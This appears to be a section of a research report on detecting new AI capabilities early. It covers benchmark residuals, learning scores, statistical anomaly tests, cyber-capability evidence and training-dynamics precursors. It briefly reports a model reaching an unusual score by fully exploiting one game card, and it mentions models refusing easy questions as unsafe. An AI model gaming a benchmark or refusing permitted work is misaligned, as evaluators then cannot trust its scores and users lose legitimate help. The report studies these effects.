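The report also identified a skill the models failed to learn. In Earthborne Rangers, damage removes cards from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck runs out. An expert loses about 0.6 cards a round this way and can play for about 15 rounds a day. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 lost 2.1 cards a round and lasted fewer than eight rounds. A player who chooses cards at random loses 3.5 a round. The models also kept building similar decks, even though the best deck can earn about twice as many objectives as the worst.

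On 27 July, Epoch AI introduced a direct measure of learning:

learning score = result after ten games − result after two games

Each result is the better of a model's last two games. The shorter run serves as the control because the model has no practice games and must try to score as high as possible from the start. At the end of July, the learning scores were either negative or too small to distinguish from zero.

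### The audit, the card and the gain of five objectives

Generality Labs, which Epoch AI hired to audit the benchmark, found no particular flaws in it as a game but said that, as a test of learning, it "frustrates and weakens itself through under-eliciting". The models' notes filled up with irrelevant anecdotes and unresolved contradictions. The auditors suggested making models reorganise their notes regularly, warning them before compaction, and giving them many more practice games.

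On its EBR-bench page, Epoch AI accepts much of the criticism but rejects most of the remedies, because it wants to measure how well models organise their own notes. That is a reasonable aim, but it means a model could score near zero either because it cannot learn from practice or only because it is bad at keeping notes.

Epoch AI's own experiments showed that the harness affected scores. Compacting a model's history earlier raised GPT-5.5's score by 13.3 percentage points, or nearly three objectives, but lowered Claude Fable 5's by 11.9 points. Playing 18 games helped little more than playing ten, and using the developers' own coding harnesses made no significant difference in informal trials. Poor elicitation therefore probably hid some ability, but there is no direct evidence that it hid much learning.

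GPT-6 Astra's score then rose sharply in September, largely because the model fully exploited one card, which lets a player avoid much of the damage and travel that make the game difficult. Earlier models had used the card without working out how to exploit it fully, though the best human player in Epoch AI's study had done so. Epoch AI banned the card on 22 September so that the benchmark would not depend on finding a single trick. Several other leading models scored about the same with and without the card.

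Finding the trick could count as learning, but only if Astra found it through practice. If Astra saw the card's value when it first read the rules, it would have scored just as high after two games, and its learning score would be close to zero. The overall score doesn't show which happened, so an evaluator should look at how a model achieved an unusual score before treating it as evidence of a new ability.

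Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released on 22 September, showed clearer evidence of learning. In October, Epoch AI reported that, in one experimental setting, the model completed five more objectives after ten games than after two. Other leading models gained two or three. Epoch AI now runs each configuration five times. If single runs varied with a standard deviation of two objectives, the 95% margin of error on a learning score would be about 2.9. A gain of five would then be convincing, while gains of two or three could be noise. The figure of five may also somewhat overstate the model's learning, because Epoch AI selected it from several settings.

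Since September, Epoch AI has analysed learning scores internally instead of publishing them as charts. The public leaderboard shows only overall scores, so outsiders can no longer easily follow the measure that would be most useful as a warning.

### Comparing the dates with headline scores

The two headline measures here are the ECI and the Intelligence Index. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, calculates the Intelligence Index as a weighted average of about ten benchmarks.

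| Date in 2026 | Model | ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | ECI | Intelligence Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 April | GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | 158.7 | 55 |
| 28 May | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | 157.7 | 56 |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 161.1 | 59 |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | 161.6 | 61 |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | Record, no figure | 61 |

The scores in the Intelligence Index column come from Artificial Analysis's June update, its *Four frontier launches in eight days*, *Claude Debuts Another Opus* and The Next Web. They all predate September, when Artificial Analysis rebuilt the index. MindStudio's *GPT-6 Astra Benchmarks* reports the ECI record.

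ARC-AGI-3 scores changed far more than either index in July. Opus 5's score was almost four times Sol's, but its ECI was only half a point higher, and each ECI value is uncertain by about three points either way. Claude Fable 5 had already reached an ECI of 162.5 in June. Between March and June, the leading ECI score rose at about 15 points a year, close to its usual rate.

If Opus 5's score of 30% was the alarm and Astra's ECI record was the event, the lead time was 40 days. That reading is generous because new models had set ECI records every month or two since late 2025, so another record doesn't show that a new kind of ability had arrived. Choosing 30% as the alarm threshold today also relies on hindsight.

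Scores on ARC-AGI-3 lagged behind scores in mathematics. By 11 July, Sol had scored 82.9% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, according to The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026), but only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. Astra raised the FrontierMath score to 98%. It also improved in other areas, such as turning known software flaws into working attacks, so its ARC-AGI-3 score was part of a fairly broad advance.

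The size of that advance on the Intelligence Index depended on the version of the index. At launch, Astra and Sol both scored 61 (Sol had scored 59 in July). On 4 September, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced a science test that models had nearly mastered and added harder office tasks, which put Astra four points ahead. After another update, *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* put the gap at six points, with Astra on 53 and Sol on 47. Harder tests of ordinary work were enough to reveal some of Astra's progress that the old index had missed. On the new coding test, for example, Astra scored 59% and Sol 40%.

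With a different harness, the ARC-AGI-3 jump comes earlier and is more gradual. In March, a harness built by outside researchers raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but left it at 0% on another. Tests with OpenAI's settings showed that Sol already had much of the ability in July. The Next Web reports that Opus 5 finished every level with a harness from Nvidia, and Strands Agents, which makes software for AI agents, claims 99.95% with its own. People who build a harness can study the public games first, so these results may overstate how well the models handle new ones. Still, at least some of the September jump reflects ability that models already had in July.

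Overall scores on EBR-bench jumped when Astra was released, but the strongest evidence of learning came later. Epoch AI reported Opus 5.5's gain about a month after Astra set its record on the ECI, which includes EBR-bench. Better note-taking tools might have revealed some learning in the July models, but nobody has rerun those models with the auditors' suggested changes.

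## Telling an unusual residual from noise

GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 was so far above earlier scores that it stood out without a statistical test. An earlier warning has to rely on a smaller difference, such as one model scoring a few points higher than expected on one test, but scores vary by a few points for many ordinary reasons. Statistical methods for anomaly detection show how far a result must be from the expected one before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

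### One new model on one test

Suppose an eighth model takes the test from the earlier invented example, on which seven models all scored about 5% whatever their general capability. The new model has a general factor of 2.0 and scores 10%, or −2.2 logits, which gives the residual of 0.67 calculated earlier. An analyst can judge that residual in three steps:

1. Calculate the prediction error, the typical distance between a new score and the line. This is larger than the residual spread of 0.098, because seven models don't fix the line exactly: 0.098 × √(1 + 1/7 + 2.0²/7.0) = 0.129. The last term grows as the new model gets further from the average of the old ones.
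2. Divide the residual by the prediction error to get a *t* value of 5.2.
3. Compare this with the *t* distribution for 5 degrees of freedom (seven models minus the two numbers that define the line). Chance alone would produce a residual at least this large, in either direction, with probability *p* of about 0.0035.

If we knew the true spread was 0.098, a result 5.2 prediction errors from the line would have a probability of about two in ten million. But the spread is an estimate from seven models, and its 95% interval runs from 0.06 to 0.24. At the upper end, the residual would be only about two prediction errors.

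A *p* of 0.0035 would still be convincing if this were the only test. But if the analyst watches 40 independent tests, the chance that at least one produces a residual this large by luck is about 13%. The simplest correction is to divide the usual limit of 0.05 by the number of tests, which gives 0.00125 and requires a *t* value of about 6.5. The eighth model would have needed a score of about 11.6% to raise an alarm, and it scored 10%.

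The first result is enough to justify a second run on fresh questions. For that run the analyst has named one test in advance, so the correction no longer applies and a *t* value of 2.6 is enough. A repeat score above about 7.3% would pass.

The calculation makes two assumptions that often fail. One is that residuals follow a normal distribution. When Ho and colleagues checked this for the model behind the ECI, one test did not reject normality (*p* = 0.81), but three others did. If large residuals are more common than the normal distribution implies, the actual false-alarm rate will be higher than calculated. With a few dozen models, the analyst can check the rate by treating each older model in turn as new and counting the alarms.

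The other assumption is that the line stays straight beyond the models used to fit it. A new frontier model is usually more capable than all of them. If the test is very hard, scores may be flat up to a general factor of 1.5 and then climb, so the eighth model may just be the first to reach the steep part of the curve. Testing another model with a general factor near 2.0 would help check this. If it also scores about 10%, scores on the test probably follow general capability.

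### Several tests at once

Residuals on similar tests tend to rise and fall together, so a model can be unusual because of a combination of results that are ordinary individually. The Mahalanobis distance measures how unusual the combination is. For two tests, with each residual divided by its normal spread, the squared distance is

*D*² = (*r*₁² − 2ρ*r*₁*r*₂ + *r*₂²) / (1 − ρ²)

where *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the residuals and ρ is the correlation between them across models. Suppose two coding tests have residuals that correlate at 0.8:

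| | First test | Second test | *D*² | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | +1.5 | +1.5 | 2.5 | 29% |
| Model Q | +1.5 | −1.5 | 22.5 | 1 in 77,000 |

A residual of at least 1.5 standard deviations in either direction occurs by chance about 13% of the time, so neither model stands out on either test. Model P is good at coding for its general level, which is common. Model Q is good at one kind of coding and bad at another that normally goes with it, and evaluators should find out what the first test requires that the second doesn't.

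These probabilities assume that the analyst knows the correlation. Ten tests have 45 correlations to estimate, and errors in the estimates inflate the distance. If the correlations were known exactly, *D*² for ten tests would exceed 18 only 5% of the time. The equivalent limit is about 22 when they are estimated from 100 models, and about 59 with 20 models. Combining only three or four tests, chosen in advance, therefore makes sense for frontier models. The analyst also needs to look at the individual residuals, because squaring removes their signs and an unusually bad model gets as large a distance as an unusually good one.

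### Odd patterns of right and wrong answers

A model can also have an ordinary total score but an odd set of right answers. Psychologists use person-fit statistics to find such patterns in test-takers, for example when someone may have copied some answers. The method requires the probability that a model of a given ability answers each question correctly, which item response curves give.

Suppose six questions have these chances for two models of equal ability:

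| Question | Chance of a right answer | Model R | Model S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | Right | Wrong |
| 2 | 80% | Right | Wrong |
| 3 | 60% | Right | Wrong |
| 4 | 40% | Wrong | Right |
| 5 | 20% | Wrong | Right |
| 6 | 10% | Wrong | Right |

Both models get three right, exactly as predicted, so both have a residual of zero. To compare the patterns, we multiply the probabilities of the six results. This gives 0.19 for Model R and 0.00006 for Model S, with natural logarithms of −1.7 and −9.7. The logarithms for models of this ability would average −3.0, with a standard deviation of 1.25, so R is 1.1 standard deviations above the average and S is 5.3 below it. On a longer test, a result more than about two standard deviations below the average would be worth investigating.

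The next step is to read the questions on which the model did unexpectedly well or badly. If the unexpected right answers are all to questions that have been public for years, the model has probably memorised them. If the model refuses some easy questions as unsafe, its unexpected failures will cluster among those questions. A new ability is a better explanation if the questions it unexpectedly got right require the same thing, such as abandoning a plan, and it also does unexpectedly well on new questions that require this.

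Few outsiders can do this for existing benchmarks. Ho and colleagues used average scores in their model partly because results for individual questions were not available for many benchmarks. A tester who builds a new test can record the result for each question.

### Small residuals that add up

An ability may also arrive gradually, with each new model slightly further above prediction than chance would suggest. A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, adds up the residuals in order of release. After each one, the analyst subtracts a fixed allowance, so that small random rises don't accumulate, and resets the total to zero if it falls below zero. With an allowance of 0.5, five residuals, measured in units of their normal spread, give this result:

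| Release | Residual | Minus allowance | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 2.1 |

No residual here is large enough to notice by itself, since chance produces a residual of 1.2 or more about once in nine releases. An alarm set at a total of 2 would go off at the fifth release.

Even when the residuals are pure noise, the total reaches the threshold of 2 about once every 39 releases, so someone watching 40 tests would get about one false alarm with every new model. Raising the threshold to 4 cuts this to roughly one false alarm every eight releases across all 40 tests. But detecting a real rise of one standard deviation then takes about eight releases on average, and the five models above would not have triggered an alarm. A low threshold is reasonable if an alarm leads only to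 a retest that takes little work.

The method also assumes that each release provides new evidence, so the analyst should enter only one version per base model. The prediction line must stay fixed, because refitting it after every release would gradually move it up toward the new scores and hide the drift.

### Whether benchmarks still agree

Lun Wang's suggestion was to watch the correlations between existing evaluations. The analyst can test a change in one correlation by converting each value *r* to ½ ln((1 + *r*) / (1 − *r*)) and dividing the difference by

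√(1/(*n*₁ − 3) + 1/(*n*₂ − 3))

where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of models in the two periods. Suppose the correlation between a mathematics test and a coding test falls from 0.9 to 0.6, with seven models in each period. The converted values are 1.47 and 0.69, and the difference between them is 1.1 standard errors. Chance would produce a change at least that large 27% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real change of this size, the analyst would need about 29 models in each period.

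The best comparison in Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* uses seven models per period. On five benchmarks, the first component explained 92% of the variance among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 77% among those released in the following six months. Krakauer argues that the fall reflects real divergence, because each period is too short for general progress to matter much. But the average score also rose from 59% to 80% between the two periods. Tests that have become easy separate models less well, which can lower correlations even if no new kind of ability has appeared.

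The paper also removed each period's own first component and examined what was left. The remaining correlation between competition mathematics and graduate-level science fell from 0.92 to 0.13. With so few models, this large drop is only roughly 1.8 standard errors, and it was one of ten pairs.

Krakauer's most impressive figure, *p* = 0.004, comes from a cumulative sum test on the first component's share of the variance, recalculated as each model joined the table. The test placed a change in early 2024. Each value uses all the models behind the previous value plus one more, so the sequence changes smoothly. The test compares it with random reorderings, which are jagged, so the sequence can look significant even if the correlations have not changed. Krakauer acknowledges the overlap and says the test also does not distinguish a trend over time from a structural change.

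Two other checks in the paper point to the same weakness. Parallel analysis found no second component in any of the seven sets of models it could test. Adding one model, DeepSeek V3, rotated the first component by 6.4 degrees, and removing that model from the full set rotated it by 5.6 degrees. At this sample size, a shift in correlations may reflect little more than one model's residual. A real test would compare separate periods on a fixed list of benchmarks and include small and mid-sized models to enlarge the sample.

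### Ordinary causes to rule out

A residual that survives a retest is probably real, but it may still have an uninteresting cause.

| Possible cause | Check | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Developer specialisation | Compare the model with the developer's earlier models | They also score above prediction on this kind of test |
| Leaked questions | Write new questions of the same kind | The gain shrinks or disappears |
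| A changed harness | Run an older model in the new harness | The older model gains as much |
| More computation per answer | Give both models the same budget | The gap closes |

Specialisation is the most common of these in existing score tables, where the second dimension largely separates Claude models from others. The checks on harness and computation require rerunning older models, which costs money and becomes impossible once a developer withdraws them. It is therefore worth saving a baseline run of each leading model at several budgets before its successor appears.

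A warning can still be valid when one of these checks comes back positive. For example, an ability that appears only with a large budget is still available to anyone who can pay for it. The checks show what kind of change has happened, and therefore whether to expect it in other models and on other tests.

### The case of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected organisations its model Claude Mythos Preview to secure their software, and said it was a leap forward in finding software vulnerabilities and working out how to exploit them. Critics replied that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on several cybersecurity benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen such benchmarks, mostly about exploitation, into an index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval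 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation. The result also needs less correction for multiple tests, because Epoch AI was checking one claim Anthropic had already made. Some selection bias remains, since Anthropic presumably drew attention to cybersecurity because the results stood out.

Part of the disagreement arose because people confused two versions of Mythos Preview. Some evaluators had tested an early checkpoint, which was close to GPT-5.5, while the participating organisations received a much stronger version. Several of the tests first used to compare the models were also nearly saturated, so they could not show a large difference, whereas newer tests such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym could.

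Specialisation by Anthropic may explain some of the lead, but not all of the movement in the field, because OpenAI's model was also ahead of the trend. Leaks of test material into the training data are harder to rule out. One benchmark consists of 405 smart contracts that people had exploited between 2020 and 2025, so the training data could have included descriptions of the attacks, and Mythos Preview exploited every contract tested. The best evidence against leaks as the main cause comes from simulated networks that the UK's AI Security Institute set up. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model improved significantly on multi-step attacks.

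The benchmarks also differed in how many attempts they allowed. Models got 16 tries at each problem on OpenAI's simulated networks, eight on the smart-contract test, and one on most others. This matters little as long as every model on a given benchmark got the same number. For the Institute's networks, Epoch AI used only runs with a budget of 100 million tokens, except for the much older GPT-4o, whose score had stopped improving well before its lower limit. Unequal computation therefore probably doesn't explain the lead in exploitation, at least on that benchmark.

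The evidence on finding vulnerabilities does not pass this test. Severe vulnerabilities disclosed by 21 large organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports about 1,500 in June, more than 3.5 times the highest monthly total before Mythos. But Anthropic had provided up to $100 million of free use, so organisations were searching far harder than before, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. In the heavily checked curl library, where developers had already used several AI scanners, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and reported four that weren't real. Epoch AI concludes that the model's advantage in discovery is probably that it raises fewer false reports and judges severity better.

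Epoch AI measured the seven-month lead in cybersecurity against the calendar, not against general capability. The lead therefore doesn't show how much of the improvement is specific to cybersecurity, which is the most important question for an orthogonal test. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that Anthropic's public models could also be read as showing a step up at Mythos on the company's general index, so some of the lead may reflect general improvement. The gap between the model's cybersecurity index and its general index would separate that part from the part specific to cybersecurity.

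### When the general factor speeds up

A rise that affects all tests together leaves no residual, so detecting it requires testing the general index separately. Residuals and the index can also move in opposite directions. If new training methods speed up progress on most benchmarks but not on one, models will score below prediction on that benchmark without getting worse at it.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found a possible case. It fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of progress and tested how well each curve predicted later models from earlier ones. For three of the measures (the ECI, METR's time horizons and a mathematics index), the best predictions came from separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, with the reasoning line two to three times as steep. Progress on the fourth, WeirdML V2, fitted a single straight line. In WeirdML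 V2, a model has five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent training hasn't focused on such conditions, but it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change.

The measures that show acceleration mostly cover mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers, so calling the change general may overstate its breadth. Epoch AI warns that ECI estimates from before 2023 are very uncertain, which makes the size of the change harder to judge.

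Automatic detection is not yet reliable enough to act on. Ho and colleagues' method had an average false-alarm rate of 38%, ranging from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. At the average rate, if one period in ten contained a real acceleration and the method caught every one, only about 23% of its alarms would be real. On actual scores, the method found a change in 2024 that fell just short of the doubling required for a detection.

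A single model far above the trend is especially hard to interpret. Suppose a general index has risen by 15 points a year and a new model lands six points above the trend line. If this is a one-off step, later models should stay about six points above the old line. If the rate has doubled, that gap should grow by 2.5 points after two months and 7.5 after six. Since each ECI value is uncertain by about three points either way, two months is too soon to tell, but six months may be enough. Todd also points out in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that a single high result could come from an unusually large increase in training compute that the developer can't repeat.

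Anthropic's models after Mythos provide such a test. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined the company's progress with access to internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the figures, which are based on Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

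Mowshowitz says that adding unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, and that a single jump at Mythos then no longer explained the result adequately. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, refitted METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos combined with a slope 1.63 times the earlier one also matched the data well. So the rate probably did rise, but the size of the increase depends on how large a jump the analyst allows at Mythos. METR had further evidence, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, so outsiders can check little beyond the index.

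The trend also depends on whose models define it. The blogger nostalgebraist argued in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* in November 2026 that the 2024 acceleration in the ECI came from OpenAI, whose models then led the index. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, when their rate roughly doubled too. On this reading, each company sped up once, perhaps when it began large-scale training of reasoning models. METR instead attributes perhaps 80% of Anthropic's current acceleration to AI doing part of the research. The index can't be used to tell which explanation is right, but fitting a separate line for each developer would at least prevent a change of leader from looking like a change in the whole field.

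## Signals that may move before test scores do

A residual can't reveal an ability while every model scores zero on the test for it, but the models' wrong answers or internal workings may still be changing. Researchers have looked for such changes by scoring answers more finely, fine-tuning weaker models, measuring what happens inside a network, and watching for slower recovery from disturbances. Another approach uses one model to search for unexpected abilities in another.

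### Finer scoring

A model may score zero on a test even if it occasionally produces right answers. To detect this, testers can record the probability the model gives to the right answer, as Schaeffer and colleagues did, or keep sampling. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (2023) introduced PassUntil, which generates answers to a problem until one or two pass, then divides the number of passes by the number of attempts. If a model is right once in 10,000 attempts, two passes take about 20,000 attempts. With only two passes, the true rate could be anywhere from about an eighth of the estimate to nearly three times it, so testers need to average over many problems.

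A related measure, pass@*k*, is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, it equals 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. A success rate of 0.1% gives a 63% chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts, so the ability is already within reach of anyone who can easily check that many answers. Estimating pass@*k* for more attempts than the tester can run is harder. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) found that the standard methods predict poorly from limited data.

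Lucky guesses can also look like early progress. PassUntil only suits tasks where guessing scores zero, which rules out multiple choice. Even open-ended questions need a baseline for guessing. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) note in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* that always giving the most common answer from the training set scores 2.6% on GSM8K.

GPT-4 is probably the largest system on which finer scoring has worked. OpenAI forecast some of GPT-4's results from models trained with as little as a thousandth of its compute, although *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* notes that OpenAI has not disclosed the method. The forecasts were also for tasks on which smaller models already scored above the floor.

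While test scores are at the floor, the probability of the right answer may not move either. Snell and colleagues still saw abrupt rises on MMLU and CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, when they measured this probability. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) followed small language models from the public Pythia family through training, with ten random starting points for each of five sizes up to 410 million parameters. On tasks such as continuing a repeated sequence, the probability of the right token stayed very small and then jumped between two saved checkpoints. Most checkpoints were 1,000 steps apart, so the study could have missed a brief gradual rise.

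Attention patterns determine which earlier tokens a model draws on. Copying them from the later checkpoint into the earlier one recovered most of the ability, so the rest of the earlier network was already nearly ready. If a component doesn't affect the answer until the others are in place, no scoring rule can detect it before then.

### Fine-tuning a weaker model

In the 2021 scratchpad experiment, fine-tuning revealed the benefit of written steps in models far smaller than prompting required. Snell and colleagues turned this kind of gap into a forecast:

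1. Take several checkpoints of a model that still scores at chance on a task.
2. Fine-tune each checkpoint on different numbers of solved examples.
3. For each number of examples, find the training loss at which accuracy starts to rise.
4. Extend the trend down to the few examples that fit in a prompt.

The trend they fitted is

*E*(*D*) = *k*(ln *D*)^α + *C*

where *E* is the loss at which the ability appears after fine-tuning on *D* examples, and *k*, α and *C* come from the data. In an invented case with α = 1, the ability might appear at a loss of 2.2 with 10,000 examples, 2.1 with 1,000 and 2.0 with 100. A prompt with ten examples should then be enough once a better model reaches a loss of 1.9.

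Snell and colleagues used checkpoints of the 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model to forecast when the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions would rise above chance on four benchmarks. On each benchmark, the forecast loss was within 0.1 of the true value. They then removed the strongest checkpoints to see how early a forecast could succeed. Measured as a multiple of compute, the lead was 4.3 on MMLU and 3.9 on GSM8K, but only 2.3 on a grammar test and 1.9 on CommonsenseQA. If a developer's training compute grew fourfold each year, those leads would range from less than six months to about 13 months.

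They also made a forecast closer to the frontier. All three Llama 2 models, the largest with 70 billion parameters, solved less than 0.2% of the programming problems in a benchmark called APPS. The method predicted that the ability would appear at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. Checking this prediction would require a larger Llama 2 model, trained on the same data.

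This dependence on an unchanged recipe is the method's main weakness as an early warning. Snell and colleagues don't know whether their trend holds for models with a different architecture or training method, and orthogonal tests are meant to catch abilities that come from such changes. Someone must also write a few hundred solved examples of an ability no model has yet.

A model's failure to learn a skill from fine-tuning is also only partly reassuring. Dong (2026), in *The Kinetics of Training*, found that small models trained for too long on ordinary text could no longer learn a skill that had been withheld from them, even though their loss had kept falling. Resetting some of their attention weights restored the ability to learn it in all six cases. A tester who had only fine-tuned the late checkpoint would have wrongly concluded that this kind of model couldn't learn the skill.

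### Grokking and progress measures

The clearest evidence of hidden progress comes from grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and then, much later, suddenly starts to generalise. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer network to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. The network soon got all of those right but failed on the rest. Its accuracy on unseen sums rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data).

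Nanda and colleagues worked out from the weights how the trained network does this. It turns each number into an angle on a circle, adds the two angles, and picks the answer whose angle matches best. With only one circle, the best answer would barely beat the second best (match scores of 1 and 0.998), so the network uses five circles, each with its own frequency, and adds up the scores.

| Phase | Epochs | Inside the network | Accuracy on unseen sums |
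|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | It stores the training answers | Low |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | It builds the circle method alongside them | Still low |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | A penalty on large weights removes the stored answers | Rises suddenly |

Two progress measures track the second phase, circuit formation. Restricted loss is the network's error when researchers keep only the five frequencies in its output, and it begins to fall during this phase. Excluded loss is the error on the training sums when researchers remove those frequencies, and it rises as the network comes to rely on them. Both measures change during the 8,000 epochs in which the test score stays low.

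Nobody could have used these progress measures as a warning, because the five frequencies they rely on came from the finished network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that researchers typically derive progress measures from a finished network and then apply them to earlier checkpoints. Nanda and colleagues also measured how concentrated the weights were in a few frequencies, which doesn't require knowing which frequencies matter. That measure rose sharply only during cleanup, together with the test score. They say they cannot predict when the jump will happen.

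### Precursors in language models

A mechanism found in one model can still provide a warning for the next if its parts form in the same order in both. This works for induction, the ability to continue a repeated sequence by finding where the current token appeared before and copying what came next. Induction depends on an attention head (a unit that controls which tokens the model draws on) that attends to the previous token, and this head forms before induction appears.

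*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* used that head for the forecasts described earlier. Across 30 two-layer models that differed only in their random starting point, the head formed a median of 975 steps before induction. Dong predicted when induction would appear in six unseen Pythia models of up to a billion parameters, with a median error of 5%. This is compatible with Baherwani and colleagues' finding that timing is random, because the precursor shows how far a particular run has got even though the arrival time varies between runs.

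The precursor can also form for other reasons. The cruder indicator mentioned earlier failed because looking at the previous token helped with a different task in those runs. Also requiring a slight improvement in the model's behaviour fixed this and still gave a median lead of 1,900 steps. The combination worked better than either sign alone, but it requires knowing the ability and the parts that produce it.

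### Order parameters and the local learning coefficient

Some researchers have looked for measures that rely less on knowing the mechanism. In physics, an order parameter is a number that describes a system's state across a transition, such as a magnet's magnetisation, which disappears when the magnet gets hot enough. In *Order parameters and phase transitions of continual learning in deep neural networks*, Shan, Li and Sompolinsky (2024) derived several order parameters for networks that learn two tasks in succession.

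One of these, γ, measures how similar the tasks are. When the number of training examples per neuron is between 1 and 1/γ², a network with a separate output for each task retains the first task perfectly but can't generalise on the second. Above 1/γ², it abruptly starts to generalise. That threshold is 1.4 for a similarity of 0.84 and 3.7 for a similarity of 0.52. Because γ comes from the tasks and the network's initial features, the threshold can be forecast before training. But the experiments used simple networks on image tasks, and the transition concerns interference between known tasks, not the arrival of a new ability.

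*A Percolation Model of Emergence* (2024) studies a system closer to language models, a transformer trained on an invented formal language. It uses grammatical correctness as one order parameter. Narrower abilities, such as unscrambling sentences, appeared at about the time the model learned the grammar. The paper leaves open whether this could predict abilities in real language models.

The local learning coefficient can be measured without choosing a target ability. It measures how tightly the data constrain a network's parameters. In an example with two parameters, *u* and *v*, if the loss is *u*² + *v*², the settings with a loss below a small value ε form a disc whose area shrinks in proportion to ε, and the coefficient is 1. If the loss is (*u* + *v*)², changes in *u* and *v* can cancel out, so the low-loss settings form a strip whose area shrinks more slowly, in proportion to √ε, and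 the coefficient is ½. When a network develops new structure, its loss may depend on more of its parameters, which raises the coefficient.

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, estimated the coefficient throughout the training of a language model with 3 million parameters. Plateaus in the curve divided training into five stages. Four of these roughly coincided with recognisable changes, including the formation of previous-token heads and then induction heads, but the coefficient fell during one of those four. The researchers found the plateaus by smoothing the completed curve, so they identified the stages after training and did not forecast them.

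The measure is harder to trust in larger models. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, estimated it for 144 components of a one-billion-parameter Pythia model. They compared the estimates with how much the model's bracket matching changed when they disabled each component. The rank correlation was 0.64 on artificial strings of brackets but only 0.16 on ordinary text. They found that the standard estimator, which should make small changes to the weights, moved each weight by several times its own size. Other researchers have applied the measure to models with up to 9 billion parameters, but they had no independently identified mechanism to check it against.

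### Slower recovery before a shift

Many systems recover more slowly from small disturbances as they approach a sudden shift. Marten Scheffer and colleagues proposed in 2009 that this critical slowing down could give early warning of some ecological and climatic shifts. Suppose a disturbance shrinks to a fraction φ of its size at each step, while random noise keeps adding new ones. The correlation between successive deviations is then φ, and

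variance of the deviations = variance of the noise / (1 − φ²)

As φ, the correlation between successive values, rises from 0.5 to 0.9 to 0.99, the variance grows from 1.3 to 5.3 to 50 times that of the noise. An observer can watch for rising variance and correlation without knowing what the shift will be.

The signal doesn't appear before every abrupt transition, and it sometimes appears when none is coming. Alan Hastings and Derin Wysham showed in 2010 that ecological models can shift without any warning, and Sonia Kéfi and colleagues found in 2013 that similar signals also precede changes that aren't abrupt.

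The method also assumes that a system stays near a stable state, that conditions change slowly compared with the system's recovery, and that the noise is steady. Training runs fit these assumptions poorly. A network in training is still changing, and Dong found that the noise from sampling training data differed by a factor of 2.5 between networks that had formed an ability and networks stuck on a plateau, so variance can change just because the noise has. On Dong's hardest tasks, the chance that an ability would appear in the next step hardly depended on how long training had already lasted, which leaves no gradual approach to detect.

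A slow change in the training data would suit the method better. In one of Dong's experiments, models with 70 million parameters never learned induction when the relevant passages made up 26% of the mix or less, but four of five learned it at 28%. Dong's analysis of a simplified model suggests that this threshold is the kind of tipping point before which a model should recover more slowly from disturbances. To detect that slowing, a developer would have to raise the share gradually and keep measuring how quickly the model recovers.

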